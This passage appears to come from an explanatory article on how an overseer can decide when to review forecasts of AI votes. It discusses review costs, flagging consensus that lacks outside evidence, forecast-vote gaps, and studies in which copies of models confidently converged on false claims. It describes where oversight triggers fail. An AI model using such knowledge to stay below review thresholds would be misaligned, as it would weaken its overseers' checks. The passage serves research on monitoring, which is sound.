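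An average hit rate can hide large differences between questions. Suppose the forecast is right 97.5 percent of the time on 80 of 100 questions and 60 percent of the time on the other 20, which still averages 90 percent. If *a* is still 70 percent, the committee saves $1 per question on the first group and $16 on the second. Running the committee on every question yields a net gain of $150, compared with $270 for running it only on the second group. A forecaster that could flag its unreliable forecasts would be worth more to this overseer than one with a slightly higher hit rate.

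Outside evidence can be worth much more than either the forecast or the committee's vote. If the committee is right 80 percent of the time when the forecast correctly predicts its vote, and 70 percent when it doesn't, accepting the forecast gives the right answer 75 percent of the time and running the committee gives it 79 percent of the time. Checking a reliable source that is right 95 percent of the time would be worth up to $20 per question, five times as much as running the committee.

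### Uses that researchers have tried, and some they haven't

An overseer could flag questions on which a copy forecasts agreement but can't cite evidence from outside the model. Nobody seems to have tried this with forecasts, but *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system that does something similar when runs actually agree. A component called the challenger takes claims shared by every run, works out how each could be wrong, and tests for those errors. It recalculates figures from the raw data, compares a shared interpretation with the source file, and looks for requirements that every run missed. Chang and Chang propose a stricter rule, under which a system can't store a memory or approve a plan until it has recorded its evidence. They have not yet measured whether this improves decisions.

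A large gap between a forecast and the real vote could be another reason for review. In the invented example about 3,599, the forecast was 90 percent yes and the vote was 68 percent yes. If the forecast had been correct, a yes vote that low would have occurred only about 0.2 percent of the time. The gap would have justified a review, and the majority was in fact wrong. But a model that always forecasts too high would trigger a review of almost everything, so the overseer would first have to correct for the model's usual bias.

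Researchers have tested similar methods for choosing answers, not for triggering reviews. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the Surprisingly Popular rule did no better than a majority vote on most of the models they tried. But in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, Goel (2023) found that picking surprisingly likely responses from GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 improved accuracy by up to 24 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Those models are very old, and the method did not use forecasts of a vote.

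For groups whose members talk to each other, the safest course is to test the group as it will be used, with the same prompts, size and number of rounds. Researchers did this in the experiments on discussion and naming games. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) suggests a test that needs less compute: let pairs of copies discuss claims known to be false and check whether they drift towards accepting them. In the paper's own experiments, which used models with at most 9 billion weights, some groups confidently agreed on false claims.

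Adding independent evidence has the most support. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), consensus among different models beat self-consistency by 6.6 points on GPQA, 3.3 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 20 points on AIME 2024, although AIME has only 30 problems. The two methods tied on tests where single models already scored near the maximum. Hossain and colleagues used 100 examples with trusted labels to choose among voting rules. On eight outside datasets, their method always chose a plain majority vote, so it made no difference there.

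A few outside checks may not be enough to correct a group that has already agreed on something false. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) estimates that a group of N members needs N × log(7/4) checks, or 56 for a group of 100. If seven eighths of the members start out wrong, and each check corrects a randomly chosen member if that member is wrong, that many checks bring the wrong share down to about half.
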